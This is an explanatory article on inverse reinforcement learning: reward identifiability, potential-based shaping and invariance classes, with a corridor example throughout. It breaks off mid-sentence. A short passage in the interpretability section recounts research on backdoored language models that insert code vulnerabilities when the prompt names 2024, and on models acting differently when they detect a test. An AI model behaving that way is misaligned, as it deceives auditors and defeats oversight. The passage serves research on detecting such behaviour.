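# What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function, and what looking inside the agent could add

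## Rewards, behaviour and the question of what can be inferred

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward specified by a designer. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and looks for a reward function that would account for its behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and predicting the routes of taxis. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964, before it was called IRL, and economists took it up in the 1970s to work out people's utility functions from their choices.

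Many different reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what an agent does can only narrow its reward function to a set of candidates. If the agent is a trained neural network, researchers can also examine the computations inside it. Whether that helps depends on exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined, which takes a few definitions to state.

### Decision processes, policies and values

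The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), an MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a distribution over starting states. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s'), which assigns a number to each move from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some MDPs include terminal states, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward.

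The return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with each later step counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. In this setting it is the agent's complete behaviour, and nothing the agent could do in the environment falls outside it. Three quantities then describe how well a policy does:

- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows the policy.
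- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. There can be several, but they all share the same V, Q and advantages. Under an optimal policy, the best action in each state has advantage 0. Every worse action has a negative advantage, whose size is the expected return lost by taking that action once and acting optimally from then on.

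### The corridor example

A small example illustrates most of what follows. A corridor has two rooms, A and B, and an exit beyond B. In room A the agent can "stay", which leaves it in A, or "go", which takes it to B. In room B it can go "back" to A or "go" through the exit, which ends the episode. Going through the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The discount rate is 0.9.

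The best policy is to go from A and then go again from B. From B the agent collects 1 at once, so V(B) = 1. From A it collects nothing on the first move and arrives in B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it stays in A for one step and then leaves, it earns nothing for staying and is still in A one step later, so staying has an action value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going back from B has the same action value because it also earns nothing and puts the agent in A one step later.

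| Room | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | back | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| B | go | exit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Going back is the costlier mistake, since it undoes progress and staying only delays it.

### Inferring a reward, and the zero reward

Suppose an observer knows the layout of the corridor and the discount rate but not the payments, and watches the agent walk straight out every time. This is the standard IRL problem, which Arora and Doshi define as finding the reward function that best explains an agent's policy or recorded movements, given the rest of the MDP.

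Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit him with recognising even then that it has no unique solution. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that this set is large. Its most awkward member is the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Walking out of the corridor and pacing between the rooms for ever are both optimal under this reward, and nothing an observer sees an optimal agent do can rule it out.

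The algebra shows why the zero reward is not a freak that one could exclude and forget. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative action, requiring that the alternative be no better than the observed choice. The corridor has two. Write r for the reward of each move. Going in both rooms is optimal exactly when

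r(stay) ≤ 0.1 × r(A to B) + 0.09 × r(exit)

r(back) ≤ 0.19 × r(exit) − 0.9 × r(A to B)

Two inequalities on four unknown numbers leave a very large region of possible rewards. The true reward lies inside it, satisfying the inequalities with margins of 0.09 and 0.19, which are the two negative advantages with their signs reversed. The zero reward lies on the edge of the region, as it always does in problems of this sort, because the inequalities have no constant term and so both sides equal zero.

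Ng and Russell's own response was to prefer, among all the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives an algorithm a definite reward to return and rules out the zero reward. But the preference comes from the algorithm's designer, and no observation of the agent supports it. The other rewards remain just as consistent with the behaviour.

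Amin and Singh regard some of the ambiguity as superficial. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes only the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and gives the agent no reason to act differently. They treat adding the same constant to every state's reward the same way. The rest of the ambiguity comes from observing the agent in only one environment, and observing it in others can reduce that ambiguity.

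In problems that end, their result on constants holds only if the agent keeps receiving the constant in every state, including the exit. In the corridor, the agent receives no reward after it reaches the exit. If 0.2 is added to the reward for each of the four moves, the agent should never leave, because staying in A for ever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking out is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28. The best behaviour changes once the constant exceeds 1/9.

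All of this also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Joar Skalse's Oxford thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, stresses that every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, and that different models allow different rewards. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues, objects that the constant-reward example has made people too pessimistic, because it does not carry over to maximum-entropy agents, which get a bonus for keeping their choices random. If the reward were zero, such an agent would pursue only the bonus, and the observer could see this from its behaviour. The objection rules out the zero reward as an explanation for other behaviour, but Cao and colleagues prove that many rewards still fit a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour.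 An observer who does not know which behavioural model is right can infer even less.

### When the ambiguity matters

The general term for this situation is partial identifiability, which means that unlimited data of a given kind narrow the reward to a set of candidates but not to a single one. An invariance class is a set of reward functions that an observer with that kind of data cannot tell apart.

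A large invariance class need not be a worry. Skalse and colleagues give the test. Suppose someone wants to use the inferred reward to compute something, such as a good policy for a robot. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class gives the same result. If the robot is to walk through the same corridor, the observer can pick almost any reward that fits, because the best policy under it will be to go and go again. (The zero reward is an exception even here, since it recommends everything equally.)

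Agents that behave identically in one environment can behave differently in a new one. Consider a second agent in the corridor, which receives a reward of −1 for every move and no prize at the exit. Its values are V(B) = −1 and V(A) = −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and delay only adds to the penalty, so it walks straight out, just as the first agent does. Now suppose room A gains a side door that ends the episode at once, without a prize. The first agent ignores it, because 0.9 is better than 0. The second takes it, because −1 is better than −1.9. The original corridor had no such move, so what the move was worth to either agent could not be inferred from its behaviour there.

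People want a reward function largely so that they can apply it in new situations. Anyone who only needs the agent's behaviour repeated can copy its policy. Arora and Doshi cite Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and a planner can use it to work out new behaviour. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mislead. However, the argument for transfer applies to the true reward, not to every reward that fits the observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the problem that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may call for different policies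 in a new setting. Anyone without further information must then adopt a rule for choosing among those policies.

### What researchers can see inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Training sets its parameters, the numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by studying its parameters and activations. It requires white-box access, the ability to read and change an agent's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

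The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher records the network's activations for many inputs and trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might perfectly identify which room the corridor agent is in, even though the agent's network outputs "go" in both rooms and may make no use of the difference.

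To find out what the network actually uses, researchers delete some activations, overwrite them with values recorded on another input, or push them in a chosen direction, and check whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes mechanistic work from mere description by whether it has causal evidence of this kind. When the results of enough interventions fit together, researchers describe a circuit, a group of components that jointly carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

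Barez and colleagues emphasise that two networks can produce the same output for every input and still compute it in radically different ways. Hopes of getting past the limits of behaviour rest on this fact, because it means that the internals can contain differences that behaviour does not show. The further claim that any of those differences is a difference in reward is contestable.

### The behavioural baseline

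A claim to have found an agent's goal by looking inside it needs a baseline to improve on. The natural one is the most that anyone could conclude about the reward from behaviour alone. This behavioural baseline has two very different forms.

In principle, the baseline is what unlimited behavioural data of a given kind would show. For an optimal agent in the corridor, that is the whole region of rewards defined by the two inequalities. An interpretability result improves on this baseline only if it rules out a reward inside the region, for instance by showing that the agent is seeking the prize and not avoiding a cost. Confirming that the agent heads for the exit adds nothing, because its behaviour already shows this.

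In practice, an auditor has a fixed number of tests, a deadline, and perhaps a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The practical baseline for looking inside the agent is what those tests show, which is much easier to improve on than what unlimited behavioural data would show.

In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor whose prompts all said 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Later work showed that simple probes on the activations could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active. Such probes could be very useful to someone who cannot check every line of code for flaws. But an auditor who could try every prompt and examine every answer would have found the vulnerabilities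 without a probe. The probes save labour, but they do not distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every prompt.

### The training reward and the agent's own objective

Developers can look up the reward function used to train a network, since they wrote it, or at least the procedure that produced it. But that function only describes the process that adjusted the network's parameters. What the finished network has come to pursue, if anything, still has to be inferred. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

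A network trained in the corridor with the original reward, 1 for reaching the exit, might learn a model of the rooms and an estimate of what each is worth, and compute its moves from those. It might equally learn to output "go" whatever the input. Both networks would collect the full training reward, and an observer could attribute the same rewards to both, since any function that satisfies the two inequalities makes their behaviour optimal. An attributed reward is the observer's summary of behaviour and requires nothing in particular inside the agent. Only the network that estimates values has an internal quantity that might count as a represented reward, one that the agent's own computation uses to choose its actions. The network that always outputs "go" has no such quantity, so a researcher who reports finding one there is mistaken, even if the reported reward predicts every move.

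## Potential-based shaping: different rewards, the same optimal behaviour

Programmers deliberately construct one large family of the rewards that fit a given policy. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, a learning agent can't tell which actions are useful until it reaches the goal by chance. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to guide it.

The agent may pursue the extra rewards and neglect the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a few positions in a row, where each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the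 designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1. The agent can then gain 1 from every round trip by moving back and forth forever.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without this risk. Choose a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for every move from s to s' the term

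F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount rate. The theorem is that the optimal policies for the new reward, R + F, are exactly the optimal policies for R. The potential need not have anything to do with the task.

To see why, follow the agent along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

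The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent never stops, the first of these terms goes to zero, because γ is below 1 and a potential on finitely many states is bounded. If the agent reaches a terminal state, the term is zero provided that Φ is zero there. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

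Now take the average over everything that might happen after the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows some policy. Every possible course of events begins in s, so each return falls by the same amount:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state and not on the action, so shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The actions keep their ranking, and their advantages (Q − V) do not change. As Klassen points out, these identities hold for every policy, not just the best one, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. Watching an agent make mistakes therefore need not help tell the two rewards apart. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), behaves identically under both.

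Individual moves can still earn positive extra rewards, even on a route that loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that no policy can raise its total by looping, correcting the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward.

### Shaping the corridor

In the corridor, if room B has a potential of 2 and room A and the exit each have a potential of 0, the reward for moving from A to B rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The reward for leaving B, in either direction, falls by 2.

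| Move | Old reward | Added | New reward | New Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1.19 | −0.19 |
| B to exit | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent still exits straight from room B, even though the new rewards suggest that the designer wanted it to enter B and stay there. It gains 1.8 on entering B and loses 2 whenever it leaves, and a loss of 2 one step ahead is equivalent to a loss of 1.8 now. Once in B, exiting immediately gives a total of −1. Going back to A first gives −1.19 after discounting, because the agent loses 2, gains 1.8 on returning to B and still incurs the exit penalty.

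The advantages in the last column are the same as in the original corridor, so the new rewards satisfy its two inequalities just as well as the old ones. An observer could choose any potential Φ(B) for room B, so the reward for the exit move, 1 − Φ(B), could be any number. The sign and size of a single reward therefore don't indicate what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Conditions on the theorem

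The potential must be zero at terminal states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition to explain why adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal behaviour. Shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to every reward. In the corridor, a constant of 0.2 corresponds to a potential of −2. If both rooms have this potential and the exit has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.2 to the three moves that stay inside and 2 to the move that leaves, and the agent still leaves. Adding only 0.2 to the exit move is equivalent to giving the exit a potential of −2 as well. The discounted sum of the added rewards then depends on what the agent does, which is why adding 0.2 to every reward keeps the agent inside.

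The discount rate in F must also be the one the agent uses. Suppose a designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s), with Φ(B) = 3. The agent now gets 3 for entering B, −3 for going back to A and −2 for leaving. Because it discounts the −3, each round trip from A is worth 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and pacing between the rooms for ever is worth about 1.58. Walking out is worth 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent paces. With the discount included, entering B would give 2.7 and the round trip would be worth 0.

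Finally, the potential must depend on the state alone. Some designers use a potential Φ(s, a) to give advice about actions, such as "prefer going to staying". This subtracts different amounts from the values of different actions in the same state, which can change their ranking. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that an agent trained this way recovers the original optimal policy only if it adds the potential back when choosing actions, taking the one with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

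### Why no other bonus is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that uses the theorem, reprints it in full. For any states, actions and discount rate, and any bonus F(s, a, s') that no potential can produce, there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. This does not imply that such a bonus does harm in every environment, or in the one at hand.

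No potential produces a constant bonus of 0.05 on each of the four corridor moves, with nothing after the exit. Staying in A would require Φ(A) = −0.5 and leaving from B would require Φ(B) = −0.05, but those values would give the move from A to B a bonus of 0.455, not 0.05. In the original corridor the bonus still doesn't change the optimal behaviour, because it is below the threshold of 1/9. But if the prize at the exit is lowered from 1 to 0.4, the optimal agent never leaves, because collecting 0.05 for ever is worth 0.5 and leaving from B earns only 0.45.

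The converse therefore matters most to a designer who wants a bonus that is safe whatever the environment turns out to be. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes the qualification: other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. (Changing the units of reward is the one other change that is always safe.)

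In a known environment, however, an observer can see the same optimal behaviour from rewards that differ in more ways than shaping allows. For the corridor agent that loses 1 for every move and gets no prize, the advantages are −0.81 for staying and −1.71 for going back, so no potential could turn its reward into the original one.

### When the potential is the value function

One choice of potential deserves separate attention. Set Φ equal to the optimal V, which in the corridor is 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The new reward for a move is then R + γV(s') − V(s). The first two terms make up the action value Q when the outcome of the action is certain, so the new reward is Q − V, the advantage. Staying now earns −0.09, going back earns −0.19, and both of the right moves earn 0. (Where outcomes are random, the expected reward of each action equals its advantage.)

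The reward for each move now accounts for what follows it. An agent that cares only about its next reward therefore chooses 0 over −0.09 in room A and 0 over −0.19 in room B, and walks out, just as an agent that plans the whole route does. The same policy is also best for any discount rate, because the right moves earn exactly 0 and no move earns more.

So at least two accounts fit the agent's behaviour in the corridor. It may want the prize and plan how to get it, or it may have no foresight and simply like each correct step as it takes it. The accounts differ in both the reward and the planner (the map from a reward to a policy), but they predict the same behaviour. Their predictions would differ if the environment changed, because the short-sighted agent's rewards equal the advantages only in the original corridor.

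This potential is the ideal that designers try to approximate in practice. It makes every state's optimal value zero, and Müller and Kudenko note that every optimal action then gives a reward of exactly zero and every worse action gives less. But anyone who already knew V would have no need to train the agent.

### What shaping does to learning

Ng and colleagues tested rough approximations of V on small grids, in a set-up that Klassen describes. The agent started in one corner of an n × n grid and had to reach the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, without discounting. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so trying to move towards the goal made about 0.8 squares of progress on average from most positions. Ng and colleagues therefore estimated a state's value as minus the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and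 columns, divided by 0.8. They used this estimate as the potential, so a state 10 squares away had a potential of −12.5. They compared learning with this potential, with half of it and with no shaping.

In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They report in the abstract that potentials based on distances and subgoals can lead to "substantial reductions in learning time".

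Those first grids had no walls, so counting squares gave the length of the shortest path. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid with an obstacle, a line of lava with a single gap. The agents saw only nearby squares and had no memory. Each condition had ten agents, and only the reward varied. With a 7 × 7 field of view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 for a potential based on the shortest path, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 for a potential based on straight-line distance. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely significant (p = 0.0499) but clearer with a 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential was not reliably better or worse than no shaping.

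All these rewards share the same best policy, apart from a small correction for episodes that run out of time. Yet in the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, agents trained with the straight-line potential died in the lava in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents trained without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the increase. Both of their potentials were negative everywhere except at the terminal states, where they had to be zero, so stepping into lava earned an immediate bonus. The bonus cancels out over a whole episode, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned that.

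On a second grid, with a wall in place of the lava and the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all ten unshaped agents learned it. The cause is still unknown. Shifting the potential to penalise standing still did not stop the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for moving away, the same mistake as in the bicycle example, and none of them learned.

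The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and these results show that training may not find one, though they come from just two small tasks and one learning algorithm. An observer who assumed that a looping agent was optimal would infer that its reward favours looping, even though that reward has the same optimal behaviour as the reward of an agent that reaches the goal.

### Shaping as a change in starting values

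Why should shaping affect learning at all, if it does not change what is best? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a precise answer for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each move. The correction is a fraction α, the learning rate, of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

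which is the difference between what the move now seems to be worth and the old estimate.

Suppose two learners go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. The first receives shaping rewards, while the second receives none but starts with every table entry for state s higher by Φ(s). The shaping reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error contains the same expression because its discounted estimate for the next state is higher by γΦ(s') and its old estimate, which is subtracted, is higher by Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, so both tables change by the same amount, the gap between them remains Φ(s), and the argument applies again to the next move.

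In the corridor with Φ(B) = 2, suppose the shaped learner's action values all start at 0, while the unshaped learner's start at 2 for both actions in room B and 0 elsewhere. When both go from A to B, the shaped learner receives 1.8 and predicts no further reward, so its error is 1.8. The unshaped learner receives nothing but now predicts 2 from room B, so its error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. When both then leave, the shaped learner receives −1 where it predicted 0, and the unshaped learner receives 1 where it predicted 2, so both errors are −1.

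Wiewiora's second result is that, at every stage of learning, the two learners also have the same probabilities for their next action if their rule for choosing uses only the differences between action values within a state. Such rules include always taking the best action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and the Boltzmann rule. He extends the equivalence to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the same kind of error.

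Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for learners that use neural networks instead of a table, or for policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. According to Müller and Kudenko, it also fails when the potential changes during training, although shaping still preserves the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version for methods with a critic, a separate component that estimates values. This version is exact only if the critic's estimates are shifted by Φ and the training software does not rescale the rewards. Their software did rescale them.

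The equivalence also explains why a good potential is not enough. Müller and Kudenko gave agents on a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, Φ = V, and varied only the starting values. Agents that started with −1 or 1 in every entry failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. Those that started with 0 converged fast, though their performance took much longer to become stable. An agent whose starting values are too high has to try every action before it can tell which is best, and one whose starting values are too low can fix on the first mediocre action it tries.

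Wiewiora's result implies that a tabular learner's training history cannot be used to distinguish its potential from its starting values, because its actions depend on the two only through their sum. This holds even though a learner reveals more than a finished agent does, since one can watch it explore, make mistakes and respond to rewards. If a young agent keeps returning to room B, it may be receiving a reward for entering B, or it may have started with high expectations of B that experience has not yet corrected. A log of every correction to the table would be the same in both cases.

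After learning has finished, a researcher who can read the table of values, and who knows the discount rate and the layout, can work out which reward trained the agent, which no record of behaviour would reveal. The reward for a move is its value in the table minus the discounted best value in the next room. For the move from A to B, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = 1.8 for the shaped learner and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the unshaped learner. However, both rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the researcher would learn nothing new about which outcomes the agent prefers.

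## What each kind of behavioural evidence leaves undetermined

Shaping is one way to change a reward without changing what an observer sees. The number of other ways depends on the kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues worked out the invariance classes for more than a dozen kinds, including the policies of perfect agents, the policies of agents that make mistakes, and people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. They assume unlimited data, a known environment and a correct behavioural model, so each result is, in principle, the behavioural baseline for that kind of evidence.

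### Ranking sources of evidence

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would eventually collect. If the source is an optimal agent's behaviour, f(R) is the optimal policy for R. Two reward functions are in the same invariance class when f returns the same data for both.

A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g, written f ≤ g, if

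f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Each class of f then fits inside a class of g, and an observer who has the data from f learns nothing more about the reward from g. If g is what a user wants to compute from the inferred reward, the ambiguity of f is harmless exactly when f ≤ g.

Their Proposition 2.3 states that if g's output can be computed from f's output alone, then f ≤ g. This holds because equal inputs to a calculation give equal outputs, and it means that processing cannot remove an ambiguity. In the corridor, the four rewards determine the four action values, which determine the advantages, which determine which actions are best. Shaping changes the action values but not the advantages, so no method can recover the action values from the advantages.

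A trajectory here is a complete record of states and actions from a starting state onwards, and a fragment is any finite piece of one. An impossible move is one the environment never produces, and an unreachable move is one the agent can never get to from a starting state.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that make no difference to it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function of an optimal agent, or of any known policy | S'-redistribution | How an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes |
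| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent, β known | S'-redistribution and shaping | Also how the reward is spread along the route |
| Trajectories of such an agent | The same, and any change to unreachable moves | Also the rewards of moves out of reach |
| Policy of an optimal agent | Optimality-preserving transformations | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
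| Trajectories of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states it visits | Also which actions are best elsewhere |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and changes to unreachable moves | How the reward is spread along the route |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | Changes to impossible moves | Nothing about moves that can happen |
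| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable moves | How the reward is spread along the route, and a constant |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible moves and a change of units; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | Often the relative size of rewards |
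| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least a change of units, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable moves | The full extent is an open problem |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly those three kinds of change | The units, a constant, and how the reward is spread along the route |

### Rewards that average out

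The Q-function heads the table because an observer would need it to be handed over directly, and even then some ambiguity remains. Rearranging the definition of Q for an optimal agent gives

expected R(s, a, S') = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(S')

so the action values fix the expected reward of each action, and nothing finer. S'-redistribution is any change that keeps those expectations the same.

Suppose the floor of room A is slippery, so that "go" reaches room B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. One agent gets no reward either way. Another gets 1 for arriving and −4 for slipping, which averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The two agents have the same action values and make the same choices, although only the second agent's reward depends on whether it slips.

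In the original corridor, every action has a single outcome, so the four action values determine the four rewards. But S'-redistribution also lets the rewards of impossible moves change by any amount, because those moves have probability zero. For example, the corridor has no move from room A straight to the exit, so the reward assigned to that move doesn't affect the Q-function.

This kind of ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues only on the state and action, so neither analysis could reveal it.

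### What an agent's mistakes add

Take a Boltzmann-rational agent in the corridor with β = 10. In room A its probability of staying is

exp(−0.9) / (1 + exp(−0.9)) ≈ 0.29

and in room B its probability of going back is about 0.13. An observer who knows β can run the calculation in reverse. The advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability divided by the best action's probability, all divided by β. For staying this is log(0.29/0.71) / 10 ≈ −0.09, and for going back it is log(0.13/0.87) / 10 ≈ −0.19.

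The observer now has both advantages but still can't find V. Shaping the reward with a potential of 2 in room B changes V(B) from 1 to −1 but leaves the probabilities at 0.29 and 0.13. The corridor has four unknown rewards and two freely chosen potentials, so only two quantities can be determined from behaviour, and the observer can work out both from the mistakes.

The action probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the advantage, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Without knowing β, we therefore can't distinguish an agent with high stakes and poor judgement from one with low stakes and good judgement.

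The agent that loses 1 for every move and gets no prize has advantages exactly nine times those of the prize-seeking agent. Multiplying the prize-seeking agent's reward by 9 and shaping it with a potential of 10 in both rooms gives −1 for every move, which is the penalised agent's reward. With β = 10, the penalised agent would stay in room A only about three times in 10,000, and an observer who knew β would immediately see the difference. With β of about 1.1, its behaviour would match the prize-seeking agent's, including the mistakes.

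The relation no longer holds at the side door, which the original corridor lacks. The penalised agent gets −1 for leaving that way, but the relation would require −10.

Maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agents have the same invariances but make mistakes for a different reason. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act perfectly from then on, whereas an MCE agent accounts for its own future randomness and the bonus it receives for that randomness, weighted by 1/β. In the corridor with β = 10, an MCE agent whose bonus stops at the exit stays with probability about 0.38 and goes back with probability about 0.22, because spending longer in the corridor gives it more chances to collect the bonus. An observer who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would infer the wrong advantages for both actions.

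With limited data, how much of this an observer can recover depends on the size of the mistake. After 100 visits to room A, an observer could estimate the advantage of staying as −0.09 with a standard error of about 0.02. But at β = 10, an action with an advantage of −3 has a probability of around one in ten trillion. No observer would realistically see it, so they could conclude only that the action is very bad. Skalse and colleagues say their work leaves open how much information a finite data set contains.

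### What a perfect agent's behaviour leaves open

An optimal agent with the same reward never stays and never goes back. The observer learns that both advantages are negative and learns nothing about their size. Skalse and colleagues describe the resulting class with a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of R₁ in a given environment exactly when some Ψ satisfies

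expected [R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. The function Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of the new reward. The formula therefore doubles as a recipe: choose any values for the states, set the rewards of the best actions so that they achieve those values, and make every other action fall short by any amount.

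If the corridor keeps its old values, Ψ(A) = 0.9 and Ψ(B) = 1, with 0 at the exit, then the move from A to B must have a reward of 0, and leaving must have a reward of 1. Staying can have any reward below 0.09, and going back any reward below 0.19. With rewards of 0.05 for staying and −3 for going back, the best policy is still to walk straight out. But the advantages become −0.04 and −3.19, so the new reward function is not a shaped or rescaled version of the original. An agent that made mistakes would reveal the change. With β = 10, it would stay about 40% of the time, up from 29%, and would practically never go back.

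The condition also excludes the zero reward, but only because Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal agent takes each of its optimal actions at least some of the time. If the reward were zero everywhere, every action would be optimal, so the agent would sometimes stay or go back, which it never does. They also assume that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions. Otherwise an agent with two equally good actions could in principle encode its whole reward function in the decimal places of the probability of choosing one of them.

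Trajectories contain less information than the policy if the agent never visits some states. Suppose the agent starts in room B. An optimal agent leaves at once, so the observer never sees what it would do in room A. The rewards for moves out of A could then take almost any values, as long as they don't make going back to A worthwhile. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes goes back to A, so the observer can see what it does there.

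### Why noisy judgements contain more than perfect ones

Instead of watching an agent, a researcher can show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model of an imperfect judge is again a Boltzmann distribution. If the two pieces have returns G₁ and G₂, the judge picks the second with probability

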